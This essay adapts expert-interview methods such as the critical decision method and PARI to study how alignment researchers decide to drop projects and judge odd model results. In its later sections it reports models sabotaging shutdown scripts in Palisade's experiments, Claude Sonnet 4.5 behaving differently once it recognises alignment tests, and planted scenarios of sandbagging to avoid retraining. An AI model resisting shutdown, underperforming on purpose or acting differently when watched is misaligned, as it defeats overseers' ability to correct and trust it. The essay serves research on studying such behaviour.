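When a researcher gives up on a project, the notes usually stop without explanation. Faraday's diary shows roughly when he dropped a line of work, but an analyst who wants to know why a researcher dropped one has to ask. By then the researcher has probably explained the decision to colleagues several times, and the explanation may have become neater with each telling. The critical decision method (CDM) is a way to recover what the neater version leaves out, by going over the same incident several times.

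### Going over one incident several times

The analyst and the researcher first choose an incident. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, point out that expertise often shows only in non-routine cases, because many trained people can handle the routine ones. For alignment research, a good incident is a change of direction that the researcher helped to decide, that involved a real loss, and that a newer colleague might have handled differently.

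Klein and MacGregor thought the method especially suited to work under time pressure, which a pivot seldom involves. The analyst may therefore have to focus on the few weeks when a year of growing doubt turned into action. Analysts have also used the method for desk work. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes and critiques one such study, on debugging complex computer systems.

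The researcher then tells the whole story without interruption. A question about a particular result would suggest that it mattered, and the researcher might shape the rest of the story around it.

Next, the interviewer draws up a timeline, goes through it with the researcher and asks for corrections and additions, as in Hoffman's template for a shortened version of the CDM. The timeline should include changes of mind as well as events. A researcher might have had a first doubt in March, explained it away in April and had it again in June, and an analyst who recorded only the experiments would miss all three.

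In the next sweep, the interviewer stops at each decision point and asks about it. The questions below adapt the usual probes to research.

| What the probe is for | Question for a researcher |
|---|---|
| Cues | What did you notice just before you began to doubt the project? |
| Information | Which plot, result or conversation did you rely on, and how did you come by it? |
| Goal | What were you trying to achieve that week? |
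| Expectation | What did you think the next experiment would show? |
| Mental picture | Can you draw what you thought was happening inside the model? |
| Earlier cases | Did it remind you of another project? How was it different? |
| Guidance | Were you following a rule or somebody's advice? Why did you trust it? |
| Alternatives | Did you consider doing anything else? |
| What would have changed the choice | What result would have made you carry on? |
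| Novice errors | What would a new student have done here, and what would they have missed? |

The interviewer doesn't need to use every probe at every point. "No" is an acceptable answer to the question about alternatives, since experienced people sometimes recognise what to do without comparing options.

The last two questions belong in a final sweep. They are hypothetical, so the analyst should label the answers as opinions rather than memories. The questions are still worth asking because someone who can't explain what made them stop may be able to say what would have kept them going, which gives a learner at least a rough threshold.

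The analyst turns the interview answers into a table of decisions. The table below continues the invented case of the 19 deceptive answers, in which the researcher eventually dropped the project that the fine-tuning was for and studied the rise in deceptive answers instead.

| Decision | Cues | Alternatives | What would have changed it | Likely novice error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the original project for a week | A second fine-tuned copy also gave more deceptive answers, though fewer than 19 | Note the rise and carry on; pass it to a colleague | A second copy back at about 4 in 100 | Adjusting the prompt until the rise goes away |
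| Fix the scoring rule before any more training | The scorer let most vague answers through but flagged a few with much the same wording | Fine-tune five more copies | Two colleagues' scores agreeing with the scorer's | Training five copies and scoring them all with a faulty rule |
| Drop the original project | After rescoring, 11 answers still made claims that the model contradicted when asked directly | Run both projects at half speed | The 11 turning out to be ordinary factual mistakes | Keeping the first project because so much work has gone into it |

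A table like this is easy to read, which may lead readers to trust it too much. Each row is one person's account of one case. The cue in the third row could be a good sign of deception or a habit of this researcher, and we would need other cases to find out which.

### What the neonatal nurses added to the textbooks

A study of nurses better shows whether the method finds anything new. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the method to study how nurses in neonatal intensive care recognise necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a baby's bowel dies. The disease killed 20 to 40 percent of the babies who developed it. Early detection is critical, but most babies in intensive care show some of the early signs at some point.

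Militello's team interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals for an hour and a half to two hours each. Fourteen were experts nominated by their managers, with an average of ten years in neonatal intensive care. The other five averaged two years. Each nurse first described a time when they had suspected the disease and been right. The interviewers then asked about a time when the nurse had suspected it and been wrong, and a time when the nurse had missed it or mistaken it for something else.

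The analysts divided each incident into stages, starting a new stage whenever the nurse's view of the baby's condition changed. They found 117 stages, an average of 3.8 per incident, which implies about 31 incidents. For each stage they coded the cues, how concerned the nurse was, whether the nurse suspected the disease, and what the nurse did.

The result was a way of organising the signs:

- One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly or hidden blood in the stool, make an experienced nurse mildly suspicious. The nurse starts looking for more of them and for signs of infection.
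- Signs of infection include a change of colour, less activity, more pauses in breathing, an unstable temperature and "the look of the baby". If two or more early gut signs occur along with these, the nurse will usually tell a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that they can consider stopping feeds.
- A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, means that the baby needs attention immediately.

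Nursing textbooks already listed the common signs. According to Militello, they didn't separate early signs from late ones and covered too little about the baby beyond its abdomen. Experienced nurses also judged each sign against the particular baby and checked the chart for an innocent explanation. So the interviews mainly contributed the order in which signs appear and the combinations that matter. The equivalent for alignment research would primarily be an account of which problems in a project come early, which are harmless alone, and which together justify stopping.

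The coding was fairly reliable. Two people independently coded 24 of the 117 stages, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.81 for cues, 0.82 for level of concern and 0.74 for whether the nurse suspected the disease, but only 0.50 for what the nurse did. These figures show that two readers could find the same things in a transcript, but a nurse might still tell the story differently a second time. An analyst could check this by repeating a few interviews months later without showing interviewees their first answers.

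Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experts and the less experienced nurses, and suggested that two years might be long enough to learn the strategies. That would make the findings useful to beginners but less valuable as a record of rare expertise. The study also did not test the signs against medical records, which is a bigger limitation. Interviews about memorable cases can't show how often a swelling belly is harmless, although asking nurses about hunches that proved wrong helps a little.

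Interviewers could ask alignment researchers for the same kinds of case: a project they were right to drop, one they were wrong to drop, and one they should have dropped sooner. The second kind will be the hardest to find, because researchers rarely learn how an abandoned project would have turned out.

### A pivot on the public record

An analyst can learn a lot about some pivots before interviewing anyone. In 2025, for example, Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind stopped focusing on a technique called the sparse autoencoder, then announced a broader move to what it calls pragmatic interpretability.

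As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes:

f = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = Df + d

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The columns of D are the dictionary, f gives the amount of each entry to use, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the other quantities to make x̂ close to x while keeping most of f at zero. A common way to do this is to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ, where a larger λ forces the autoencoder to use fewer entries. The hope was that each entry would stand for one concept that the model uses and a person can understand.

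In an early progress update, the Google DeepMind team said its two main goals were to scale autoencoders to larger models and to study them further. The team also mentioned a forthcoming design that improved the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Nanda later said that he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. The team had a score it could improve, but a better score didn't show that the technique was useful. At first the question was whether autoencoders were on the way to a full, understandable breakdown of a model. Eventually it became what anyone could do with them.

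Smith, Rajamanoharan and other members of the team published the main test in 2025. The task was to use a model's activations to detect harmful requests, even when the user had added a jailbreak. They compared autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations. They reasoned that a classifier using only a few meaningful concepts should be less easily misled by accidental patterns in its training examples, and so should handle new jailbreaks better. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks not seen in training.

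The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using one dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training examples. One using about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones. The team suspected that its autoencoders had been trained on too little chat, but training them further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help the team notice accidental differences in the data, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Cleaning these up may have helped the linear probe too, which would have biased the comparison slightly against autoencoders.

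Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but said it would not have been enough for a pivot by itself. They also cited other negative results on probing, on removing knowledge from models and on steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). One of the papers behind these results, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at spotting accidental patterns in data. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote that paper, so it was not entirely separate evidence.

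In an exchange that Sam Marks of Anthropic copied to a forum, Nanda listed what had changed his mind. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, flaws in autoencoders kept turning up, and the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovering unexpected things. This resembles the nurses' reasoning, in which early signs are decisive only in combination. Nanda also said the team disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-request test.

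Marks didn't think the experiment tested autoencoders at all. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce classifiers that work better on new data, because a small set of sensible concepts may not be an advantage for this task. Nanda replied that the size of the gap still suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. Marks seems right about what the experiment can prove, but Nanda didn't need proof to decide whether autoencoders still deserved so much of the team's time.

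The broader pivot came later. In an interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda told Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about moving "from idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". That December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the new approach. Under this approach, a project should have a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, and a "proxy task", which tracks that goal and can be measured on today's models. Researchers should try the simplest methods first. They may follow their curiosity, but only for a period set in advance, ideally about two weeks, and should extend it at most once if they haven't found a proxy task.

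Other successful researchers work differently. According to Google DeepMind's account, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way. One project Lindsey supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a clear goal before the researchers found something interesting. A two-week limit might have ended it. Google DeepMind suggests that such freedom suits people with unusually good taste and early access to new models. That explanation is plausible, but one could say something similar about any exception that worked.

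### Questions the public account leaves open

These documents explain the pivot better than most published accounts of research. But they mostly give reasons for a conclusion, and an interviewer using the CDM would want to know how the team reached it.

| Point in the story | On the public record | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Work on scaling and improving autoencoders | The early update already complained that there was no ground truth to check them against | Why was that acceptable then, and when did it stop being acceptable? |
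| Change of question to what autoencoders can do | No exact date or trigger | Who suggested it, and what had just happened? |
| Choice of the harmful-request test | The team wanted something measurable that other people cared about and that might favour autoencoders | Which tasks did you reject? What result did each of you expect? |
| Further training on chat after poor results | The team wanted a fair comparison | How many more repairs would you have tried, and what made you stop? |
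| Judging the gap | Nanda would have accepted a result that was worse but close | How close? Did anyone write that down beforehand? |
| A new design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, that reduced some known flaws | Smith and colleagues called it an optimistic sign | Why wasn't it a reason to continue for a few more months? |
| Decision to give up the focus | Failed tasks, known flaws and few convincing uses | Which of these could you take away and still make the same decision? |
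| Disagreement within the team | Nanda mentions it but names nobody | What would have persuaded the person who least wanted to stop? |

The interviewer would finish by asking what a new member of the team would have done in early 2024. By its own account, the expert team kept improving the score, as a novice might have, so it may be more useful to ask what would have helped the team notice sooner.

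### Hazards and remedies

Hindsight affects even honest accounts. Google DeepMind writes that the strongest argument for its new approach is now that it seems to be working, which nobody could have known when the team adopted it. Its leading example also dates from after the team gave up its focus on autoencoders, because it involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Anthropic found that the model never misbehaved in its alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers steered the model away from that recognition, using a direction calculated from a single pair of prompts, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The example is a good illustration, but Google DeepMind acknowledges that its beliefs rest on many projects and not on this one.

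The remedy is to collect dated documents before the interview, such as progress updates, drafts, messages and slides. The interviewer should let the researcher give their account first, then show them the documents and note any differences. For example, the team writes that in 2024 it "would certainly have predicted" that autoencoders would help with steering of this kind. A message from that year could confirm this and might also show how confident people were.

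Reputation is harder to deal with, because a researcher who has publicly promoted a technique has reasons to describe abandoning it as wise or inevitable. Klein and MacGregor warn that experts may be unwilling to disagree with each other for professional reasons, which makes their public statements less informative. Nanda's team did admit to "significant tactical errors", but it may be easier to admit errors one has already corrected than to say the correction was a mistake.

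It would help if the interviewer came from outside the team and had no say over anyone's job. It would also help to ask everyone about a wrong decision, as Militello's interviewers did, so that having one seems normal. *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools* (Klein, 2020) describes a substitute for the usual performance review in which the manager and the employee separately list the past year's decisions and judge the quality of each decision rather than the person who made it. An analyst could use this format and leave the manager out.

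Confidentiality can remove reasons from an account without readers noticing. Google DeepMind says that its access to advanced models, training data and computing power affects which projects it chooses, but that it largely omitted these considerations so that its advice would apply to other people. That is reasonable for advice, but it means that someone studying judgment may not have all the reasons. The interviewee could mark each omission ("there was another reason here, which I can't give") so that nobody thinks the explanation is complete. If the company employs the interviewer, it can keep a full version for training its own staff and release a shorter one.

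Most pivots are also group decisions, and "we decided" may mean that one person wanted to stop, two didn't mind and one was away. Once collaborators have discussed the decision together, they will probably remember a shared version. The analyst should therefore interview them separately, ask each to draw their own timeline, and compare the timelines before showing them to anyone. It also helps to interview whoever ran the experiments, who may have had doubts first, and whoever objected. The final table should record disagreements rather than merge them, for example when one person says that the test settled the matter and another says that the decision came before the test.

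The largest hazard is overlooking projects that end without a publication, because an analyst may not know they existed. DeepMind's pivot is easy to study because the team posted results it didn't consider suitable for a paper. A collection of such cases would overrepresent people who could explain themselves well and had results to share. A better sample would come from records that researchers create whether or not a project succeeds, such as code repositories, requests for computing time and calendar entries. The analyst could list every project a team started in one year and draw some at random from those that ended unpublished.

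Researchers abandon some directions without ever deciding to. A researcher gets busy, a training run fails, and nobody restarts it. Asking "why did you decide to stop?" then invites an invented reason. The interviewer could instead ask when the researcher last worked on the project and when they realised they weren't going back. If the answers are three months apart, the interviewer can report that the researcher drifted away from the project.

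### Cheaper interviews

Commoncog's *An Easier Method for Extracting Tacit Knowledge* calls the CDM "incredibly difficult to learn" and suggests Militello and Hutton's Applied Cognitive Task Analysis, a set of simplified methods that are easier to use but somewhat less accurate and powerful. After the task diagram, knowledge audit and simulation interview, the analyst gathers several experts' answers in a "cognitive demands table", which makes themes and contradictions easier to see.

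An interviewer could adapt these methods to decisions about whether to continue a project. The knowledge audit has a standard question about times when the equipment pointed one way and the expert's own judgment pointed the other. A version for research might be "Has a score ever kept improving while you thought the work was getting nowhere?" After each example, the interviewer asks what cues and strategies the researcher used, and what a less experienced person might have got wrong.

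For the simulation interview, the analyst needs a case that unfolds in stages. Commoncog reports that Militello and Hutton found the case doesn't have to be realistic in every detail as long as it is challenging. The autoencoder story unfolds in stages, but most interpretability researchers know how it ended, so a less famous project would work better, or the same story with the technique disguised.

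An alignment team could first use the simplified methods with everyone, to find out where people's judgments differ, and then use the CDM for only two or three pivots. The DeepMind case is interesting because the team knew about a serious weakness for a long time before acting on it. The short examples alone would probably not reveal that delay, because it only becomes visible on a timeline.

A language model could make interviews even easier to run. Because the probes are mostly fixed, a model could ask them on the afternoon that a researcher drops a project, while the reasons are still fresh and no human interviewer is free. An interview allows for follow-up questions, unlike the voice memo that Nanda gave to Gemini, and a team should test the quality of those questions first. If a researcher says "it looked off" and the model offers three possible reasons, the researcher may repeat one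 of them instead of recalling the real one. The model may also have been trained on the public account of a well-known pivot and lead the researcher towards that account.

A team could compare human and AI interviewers fairly easily by randomly assigning recently dropped projects to one or the other and giving both the same probes. Coders who don't know which interviewer was used would then count the specific cues and decision points in each transcript. They should also count how often the interviewer was the first to mention a reason, and check the timelines against dated messages that neither interviewer had seen. Transcript length would be a poor measure, since an AI interviewer can keep someone talking for hours.

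## Eliciting how researchers judge surprising model behaviour

A researcher may pivot only a few times in a career, but has to decide every week whether to believe an odd result. An analyst can therefore stage that decision by giving several people the same problem and comparing what they do. If someone planted the cause of the result in advance, the analyst also knows who is right.

### Three explanations for an odd result

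A surprising result that recurs when the experiment is repeated is unlikely to be luck, and may come from a real property of the model, an artifact or a software bug. A bug makes code do something its author didn't intend, such as comparing answers with the wrong answer key, so the researcher has to correct the code and rerun the experiment. An artifact can appear even when the code works as intended, for example when a scoring rule counts some vague answers as deceptive, and usually requires a different test.

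| Explanation | Observable signs | Quick checks |
|---|---|---|
| Real property | The result survives rewording, appears in related tasks, and grows with more of the suspected cause | Reword the prompt several ways; measure the same thing by another method; fine-tune again with a new seed |
| Artifact | The result depends on one prompt, scorer or set of questions; the odd cases share a format or length; two instructions conflict | Read 20 full transcripts; have someone rescore a sample without knowing which model wrote it; change one suspect feature |
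| Bug | Scores are exactly 0 or 100 percent, or the same for every model; answers are blank or stop mid-sentence; unrelated tests change on the same day | Print the exact text the model received; run a case with a known answer; rerun the old model with the new code |

Nobody has measured how well these signs separate the three explanations, and which explanation is right depends on the claim being judged. For example, a model may disable a shutdown script because its instructions conflict. The sabotage is then real, but it isn't evidence of a drive to survive. An analyst should therefore write down the exact claim before asking anyone to judge it.

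### What scientists do with an anomaly

When the astronomers and the physicist whom Trickett and colleagues filmed saw a feature they had expected, they would name it, perhaps describe it, and move on. After noticing an anomaly, they usually proposed an explanation within the next ten remarks. The astronomers then looked for evidence mostly in the image on the screen rather than in theory. They also checked the surrounding area, noting for example that one odd pattern in the movement of gas appeared "only in this region".

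They sometimes blamed the measurement. When hydrogen gas was missing from part of the galaxy, one astronomer wondered whether the observation had covered a wide enough range of velocities. The physicist couldn't find a peak that he was sure should be there, so he changed the scale of the plot until he could see it. This was a sensible check for an artifact, but he made it because he couldn't see the peak he expected, and he might not have checked a plot that wrongly showed it.

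The astronomers discussed one anomaly, a mass of gas in which no stars seemed to be forming, on and off for about 20 minutes, and proposed seven hypotheses about it. At one point they agreed to "gloss over it", but they kept coming back to it. They knew their data were noisy, and called one telescope "that piece of garbage", but they didn't use the noise as an excuse to ignore the anomaly.

Trickett, Trafton and Schunn (2009), in *How Do Scientists Respond to Anomalies?*, compared three research scientists with five Navy weather forecasters and ten meteorology students. After an anomaly, the research scientists often imagined a possible cause, worked out what would follow from it and compared that with the data. One had modelled the flow of water around a submarine, and his results didn't match an experiment. He supposed that the experimenters had averaged a curve that really moved up and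 down. He then imagined averaging his own data in the same way and decided that they still wouldn't match, so he rejected that explanation without running anything.

The forecasters tended to correct the weather map in their heads, for instance by adding a front it didn't show. The students mostly compared one map with another, making an average of 1.8 comparisons after each anomaly and almost none before. Trickett and colleagues suggest that the students got stuck on describing the disagreement and lacked the knowledge to resolve it. The groups were small, and some of the research sessions appear to come from the earlier study. Still, an interviewer could easily look for the same difference among alignment researchers by asking, "If that were the cause, what else would you see?"

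Neither study could show whether the scientists judged their anomalies correctly, because nobody knew the true explanations.

### PARI: one expert knows the fault

The US Air Force avoided that problem by inventing the faults. Hall, Gott and Pokorny (1995), in *A Procedural Guide to Cognitive Task Analysis*, explain the PARI method, which grew out of studies of more than 200 aircraft maintenance technicians. One expert makes up a fault and describes its symptoms. A second expert, who doesn't know the cause, tries to find it by saying which tests to run. The first expert replies with what the equipment would have shown. At each step the analyst records:

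- the precursor, which is the solver's reason for the next action;
- the action, such as measuring the voltage at a particular pin;
- the result, as the first expert reports it;
- the interpretation, including which parts the solver now suspects and which the solver has ruled out.

The solver also sketches the relevant equipment at each step. Before the first action, the analyst asks what the symptoms alone suggest.

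The solver's ignorance matters because, according to Hall and colleagues, experts who don't know the cause consider a much wider range of explanations and draw on more of their knowledge than those who do. Someone who already knows that a pin is loose can go straight to it, leaving no record of how to rule out other causes.

The full procedure has nine stages:

1. Choose the experts, who then introduce the analysts to the equipment.
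2. Decide which difficult tasks the training should cover.
3. List possible faults and group those that need similar knowledge to solve.
4. Design a detailed problem for each group, with a written statement of the symptoms.
5. Have each designer solve their own problem, to anticipate the tests that others will ask for.
6. Give the problems to other experts.
7. Ask those experts whether the problems represent the job.
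8. Give the problems to intermediate and novice technicians.
9. Have senior experts who took no part review the set.

Usually only one or two technicians in a group of 25 to 30 met the standard for expertise, so the analysts often had to visit several sites to find the six to eight people they wanted. Many alignment teams would have trouble finding six to eight experts on a single topic.

The manual's main example closely resembles a faulty evaluation. A test station checks a box of aircraft electronics through a cable and an adapter. The computer reports that a resistor in the box has failed. The box is fine, but a pin in one of the station's own connectors has slipped back and no longer makes contact.

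The expert starts with the box and its connections because the station is harder to check. He disconnects the cable, measures the resistor directly and finds nothing wrong. Next he runs a standard check on the adapter. Every voltage test passes and every resistance test fails.

A novice who got the same result concluded that the adapter was broken, since the check is meant to find faults in the adapter. The expert reasoned that no part of the adapter is common to all the resistance tests, so the fault must be in the station. He then tested the station's meter, which failed in the same way, and measured the circuit section by section until he found the pin at the ninth step. The two had chosen the same test and differed only in how they interpreted the result. When several unrelated evaluations change on the same day, an alignment researcher could likewise look for something they share, such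 as a scoring script.

After the solution, the analyst takes the expert back through it in up to five review sessions, which the manual calls rehashes:

- The expert corrects the record.
- The expert lists other results that each action could have produced, and says what they would have meant.
- The expert suggests other actions that would have served the same purpose.
- The expert suggests other parts of the equipment to investigate at that point.
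- The expert groups the actions that belong together, which reveals the overall plan.

In the third and fourth reviews, the expert also rates each alternative on a seven-point scale from "much worse" to "much better" than the original choice, and explains the rating. In the example, he rated replacing the resistor "much worse" because it takes a long time and he should first check that the resistor is bad. But he rated checking the adapter first "much better" than what he had done. Without the reviews, novices might have learned a sequence that the expert wouldn't recommend.

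Novices do only the first two reviews, because they can rarely think of alternatives and get frustrated. If they get stuck on the problem itself, the first expert recaps the steps so far, then suggests what to investigate, then how, and finally what the result means. How much help they need shows which part of the reasoning they lack.

PARI's constant questions about reasons are likely to cause reactivity, but that may not matter much for training, which was the Air Force's purpose for the method.

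### The shutdown dispute as a PARI record

A dispute from 2025 shows how much of a PARI record one can fill in from published research. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported experiments by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade gave models simple maths problems and, partway through, warned them that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes did so even when told to "allow yourself to be shut down". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet always complied with that instruction.

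Some readers suspected that the models couldn't tell whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. Palisade wrote clearer instructions, which reduced the sabotage. OpenAI's codex-mini was told to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished, but still prevented it in 47 percent of tests. Warning a model that it would "never run again" increased resistance in every model tested. Palisade thought the models had probably recognised that scenario as fiction, and said it couldn't be certain why they resisted.

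Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, examined the question using Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose written reasoning the team could read, whereas OpenAI doesn't show users the full reasoning of its models. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was requesting another problem, which triggered the shutdown. The table arranges the published steps in PARI form, and "(inferred)" marks anything the write-up doesn't state.

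| Precursor | Action | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| See whether Gemini behaves as Palisade described (inferred) | Rebuild the test, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% of 1,000 runs comply | The behaviour is common enough to study (inferred) |
| Follow Palisade's next experiment | Warn the model in advance and tell it to comply | 84% of 1,000 runs comply | The instruction helps but leaves something to explain (inferred) |
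| Find out why the other 16% fail | Read the model's reasoning after the shutdown message | In the failures, it says it must finish the task or save its progress | The model can't tell which instruction has priority |
| Test that explanation | Say that shutdown takes priority, and that the model should keep requesting problems | 100% of 1,000 runs comply | Ambiguous instructions caused the failures |
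| Provoke any drive for self-preservation | Add that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% of 1,000 runs comply | No such drive overrides clear instructions here |
| Check that the new wording doesn't work only on Gemini | Try both new versions on o3 and o4-mini | No resistance in 500 runs | The explanation extends to other models |
| Remove the conflict altogether | Restore the old instructions, but ask for shutdown after the maths is finished | All three models always comply | Resistance depends on the conflict |

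The results in the table have some weak points. Palisade reported that Gemini always complied with the instruction to allow shutdown, but here it complied only 84 percent of the time. The difference is probably mostly because Palisade counted only successful sabotage, while Google DeepMind also counted a model that looked through some files before complying. The fourth row makes two changes at once, one of which is telling the model what to do. The team had noticed that the model sometimes accepted shutdown by no longer acting at all. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 percent may therefore come from that added instruction. The last row is better evidence that the conflict matters.

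The idea that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle also appeared in Gemini's reasoning in 89 percent of the failures that followed an advance warning. Google DeepMind gives no figure for the runs in which Gemini complied, so the idea may have been just as common in those.

An analyst conducting the later PARI reviews would want to know what else the team considered trying and what result would have convinced them that self-preservation was involved. One such detail came out afterwards, when an author said in reply to a comment that the new instructions had worked surprisingly well. The author had evidently expected some resistance to remain, but the write-up doesn't mention this expectation.

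Palisade replied that the two teams mostly agreed. It said it had never attributed the behaviour to a general survival motive, and that something like a drive to complete tasks explained much of it. This fairly describes its July report, which discussed a survival drive only as one hypothesis. But Palisade also said that some models it tested still resisted shutdown even when told that it took priority over all other instructions. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own test, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording.

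Palisade added that anyone can find a prompt that removes a particular behaviour, so it matters how hard researchers searched for the behaviour. Palisade had found this one on about the second attempt. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes a similar criticism of such research, that if researchers deliberately search for bad behaviour, it remains unclear how common it is elsewhere. A PARI record should therefore include the prompts that did not produce the behaviour.

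A commenter on Palisade's report tested the task-completion explanation by telling the models that they would earn points for the maths, but that if a shutdown was imminent, they would earn points only for allowing it. The models avoided shutdown in 1 of 400 runs, and in 4 of 400 when the prompt included the "never run again" warning. The commenter had adjusted the prompt using two of the models, which makes the results for those two less convincing, but o3 was not one of the two, and it never resisted shutdown.

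The models did resist shutdown, then, but these tests provide little evidence that they valued their own survival. People still disagreed about how much that should reassure anyone. One commenter argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what theorists of AI risk had predicted, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody turns you off. One of the Google DeepMind authors replied that resistance is much less dangerous if a clear instruction removes it than if a model carries its own goal from one situation to another. Both accepted the same results but disagreed about how dangerous the behaviour was, so an analyst who recorded this as a dispute about how to read the evidence would mislead a novice.

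### Problems with known answers

In PARI, the first expert knows the cause, but nobody in the shutdown dispute could play that role. Researchers can get closer to PARI by planting a property in a model and asking other people to find it. In 2025, Anthropic had teams audit a model that it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily or opposing AI regulation. There are four models per behaviour on average, so an analyst could give colleagues different versions of the same problem.

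An auditing exercise mainly tests whether participants find the behaviour. An analyst would also record what first made participants suspicious, which explanations they dropped and when. Someone who can search the training data may find a planted behaviour without having to interpret a strange answer, so the analyst should withhold the data if interpretation is the skill under study.

Other work from 2026 supplies cases that nobody planted. *Model Incrimination* presents six settings in which models act in concerning ways, and starts each investigation by generating hypotheses about the cause. It warns that behaviour alone can't establish bad intent, because a confused model may do the same thing. A related post, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, reports that changing the prompt or the setting was by far the investigators' best way to check a hypothesis, but that it can be hard to know what a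 change has altered, as with Google DeepMind's two-part instruction. The post also recommends combining several unrelated methods, since there is usually no known answer to check against.

Experienced investigators can still overstate a result. In a later exchange about *Why Did My Model Do That?*, one of them regretted wording a conclusion about o3 so strongly, because they hadn't been able to see the model's full reasoning. An analyst could ask that person how much of the reasoning they would have needed to see to justify that wording. The answer might give novices a rule for how confident to be.

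*How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* draws on more than 20 test settings and warns that conflicting instructions, or hints in the setting, can produce behaviour that only looks interesting. It advises researchers to avoid these flaws when designing settings. An analyst studying judgment, however, should keep some of the flawed settings, because noticing the flaws is part of the skill being studied.

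### A session that mixes real effects, artifacts and bugs

In the plan below, each odd result comes in three versions that look the same at first but have different causes.

| What the researcher hears | Real effect | Artifact | Bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers rise from 4 to 19 in 100 after fine-tuning | Some of the fine-tuning examples reward hiding mistakes | The new model is vaguer, and the scorer marks some vague answers as deceptive | A length limit cuts off the sentence in which the new model admits uncertainty |
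| An agent disables the script that would stop it | Its training rewarded staying on, whatever the instructions | Two instructions conflict, and neither has priority | A coding error drops the instruction to allow shutdown |
| A model does worse on maths when told that a high score will lead to retraining | Its training rewarded failing on purpose in that situation | The questions that mention retraining are harder | The answer key for those questions is out of order |
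| A linear probe detects lies with 98% accuracy | It also works on new topics and styles | Every lie in the data is longer than every true statement | The test examples are also in the training set |

Each researcher gets one randomly chosen version of each of the four results. A colleague who knows the causes prepares the cases and solves them first. The colleague should also run the likely tests in advance, so that the researcher gets measurements rather than guesses. If the researcher asks for a test that nobody foresaw, the colleague can have an AI agent run it, then remove anything in the report that gives away the cause.

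The session could run like this:

1. The researcher hears the result and says what it suggests. The analyst doesn't mention the three categories yet.
2. For up to 40 minutes, the researcher asks for tests. Each has a stated cost, such as ten minutes to read the transcripts or a day to fine-tune again, and the total can't exceed three days.
3. In two of the four cases, the analyst asks for the reason and interpretation at each step, as in PARI. In the other two, the researcher just thinks aloud and explains afterwards, so that the analyst can see whether the questions change the work.
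4. The researcher decides between a real effect, an artifact and a bug, names the specific cause, and predicts what would happen to the result if someone removed it.
5. The colleague reveals the cause only after the review sessions, because the researcher might otherwise rate the alternatives with hindsight.

The categories stay hidden at first because seeing a list of possible causes would help the researcher. Hu and Ash (2026), in *Chat Debugging*, cite research in which people generally thought of only a few hypotheses for each fault, and programmers found more faults when someone gave them a list. In their own study, students looked for faults in electronic circuits during a 30-minute exam and had to demonstrate a repair to earn full credit. The prediction in step 4 serves a similar purpose because it is harder to guess than the category.

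Someone guessing the category each time would have a 1 in 81 chance of getting all four right, so a researcher who does so probably has some skill. Three out of four is weak evidence, because a guesser would get at least three right about one time in nine. The analyst should then give the same cases to newcomers, with hints when they get stuck, and look for the step where their reasoning differs from the experts'. If both groups read the transcripts first but only the experts notice that the answers stop mid-sentence, the analyst has found a cue worth teaching.

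### Where planted cases fall short

A researcher in a session already knows that something is wrong, whereas in ordinary work they have to notice the problem first, often while thinking about something else. An analyst could partly test whether researchers notice problems by adding cases in which nothing is wrong, or by hiding an odd result in a routine report.

People may also look for a trick instead of the most likely cause. Hu and Ash describe a teaching method in which school students built faulty circuits for one another. Some recipients were frustrated and felt that the faults were intentional and too hard to find. A researcher might start asking what the colleague would have planted, just as Gemini's reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of a puzzle.

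The even mix of causes is artificial too. If most odd results in a team's work are bugs, a researcher who checks for bugs first is being sensible but will look slow on the other two-thirds of the cases. The analyst can count the causes in the team's past records and adjust the mix to match. Each planted case also has a single cause, whereas a rise from 4 to 19 could be partly real and partly caused by the scorer. A behaviour deliberately trained into a model may also be easier or harder to detect than one that emerged by accident.

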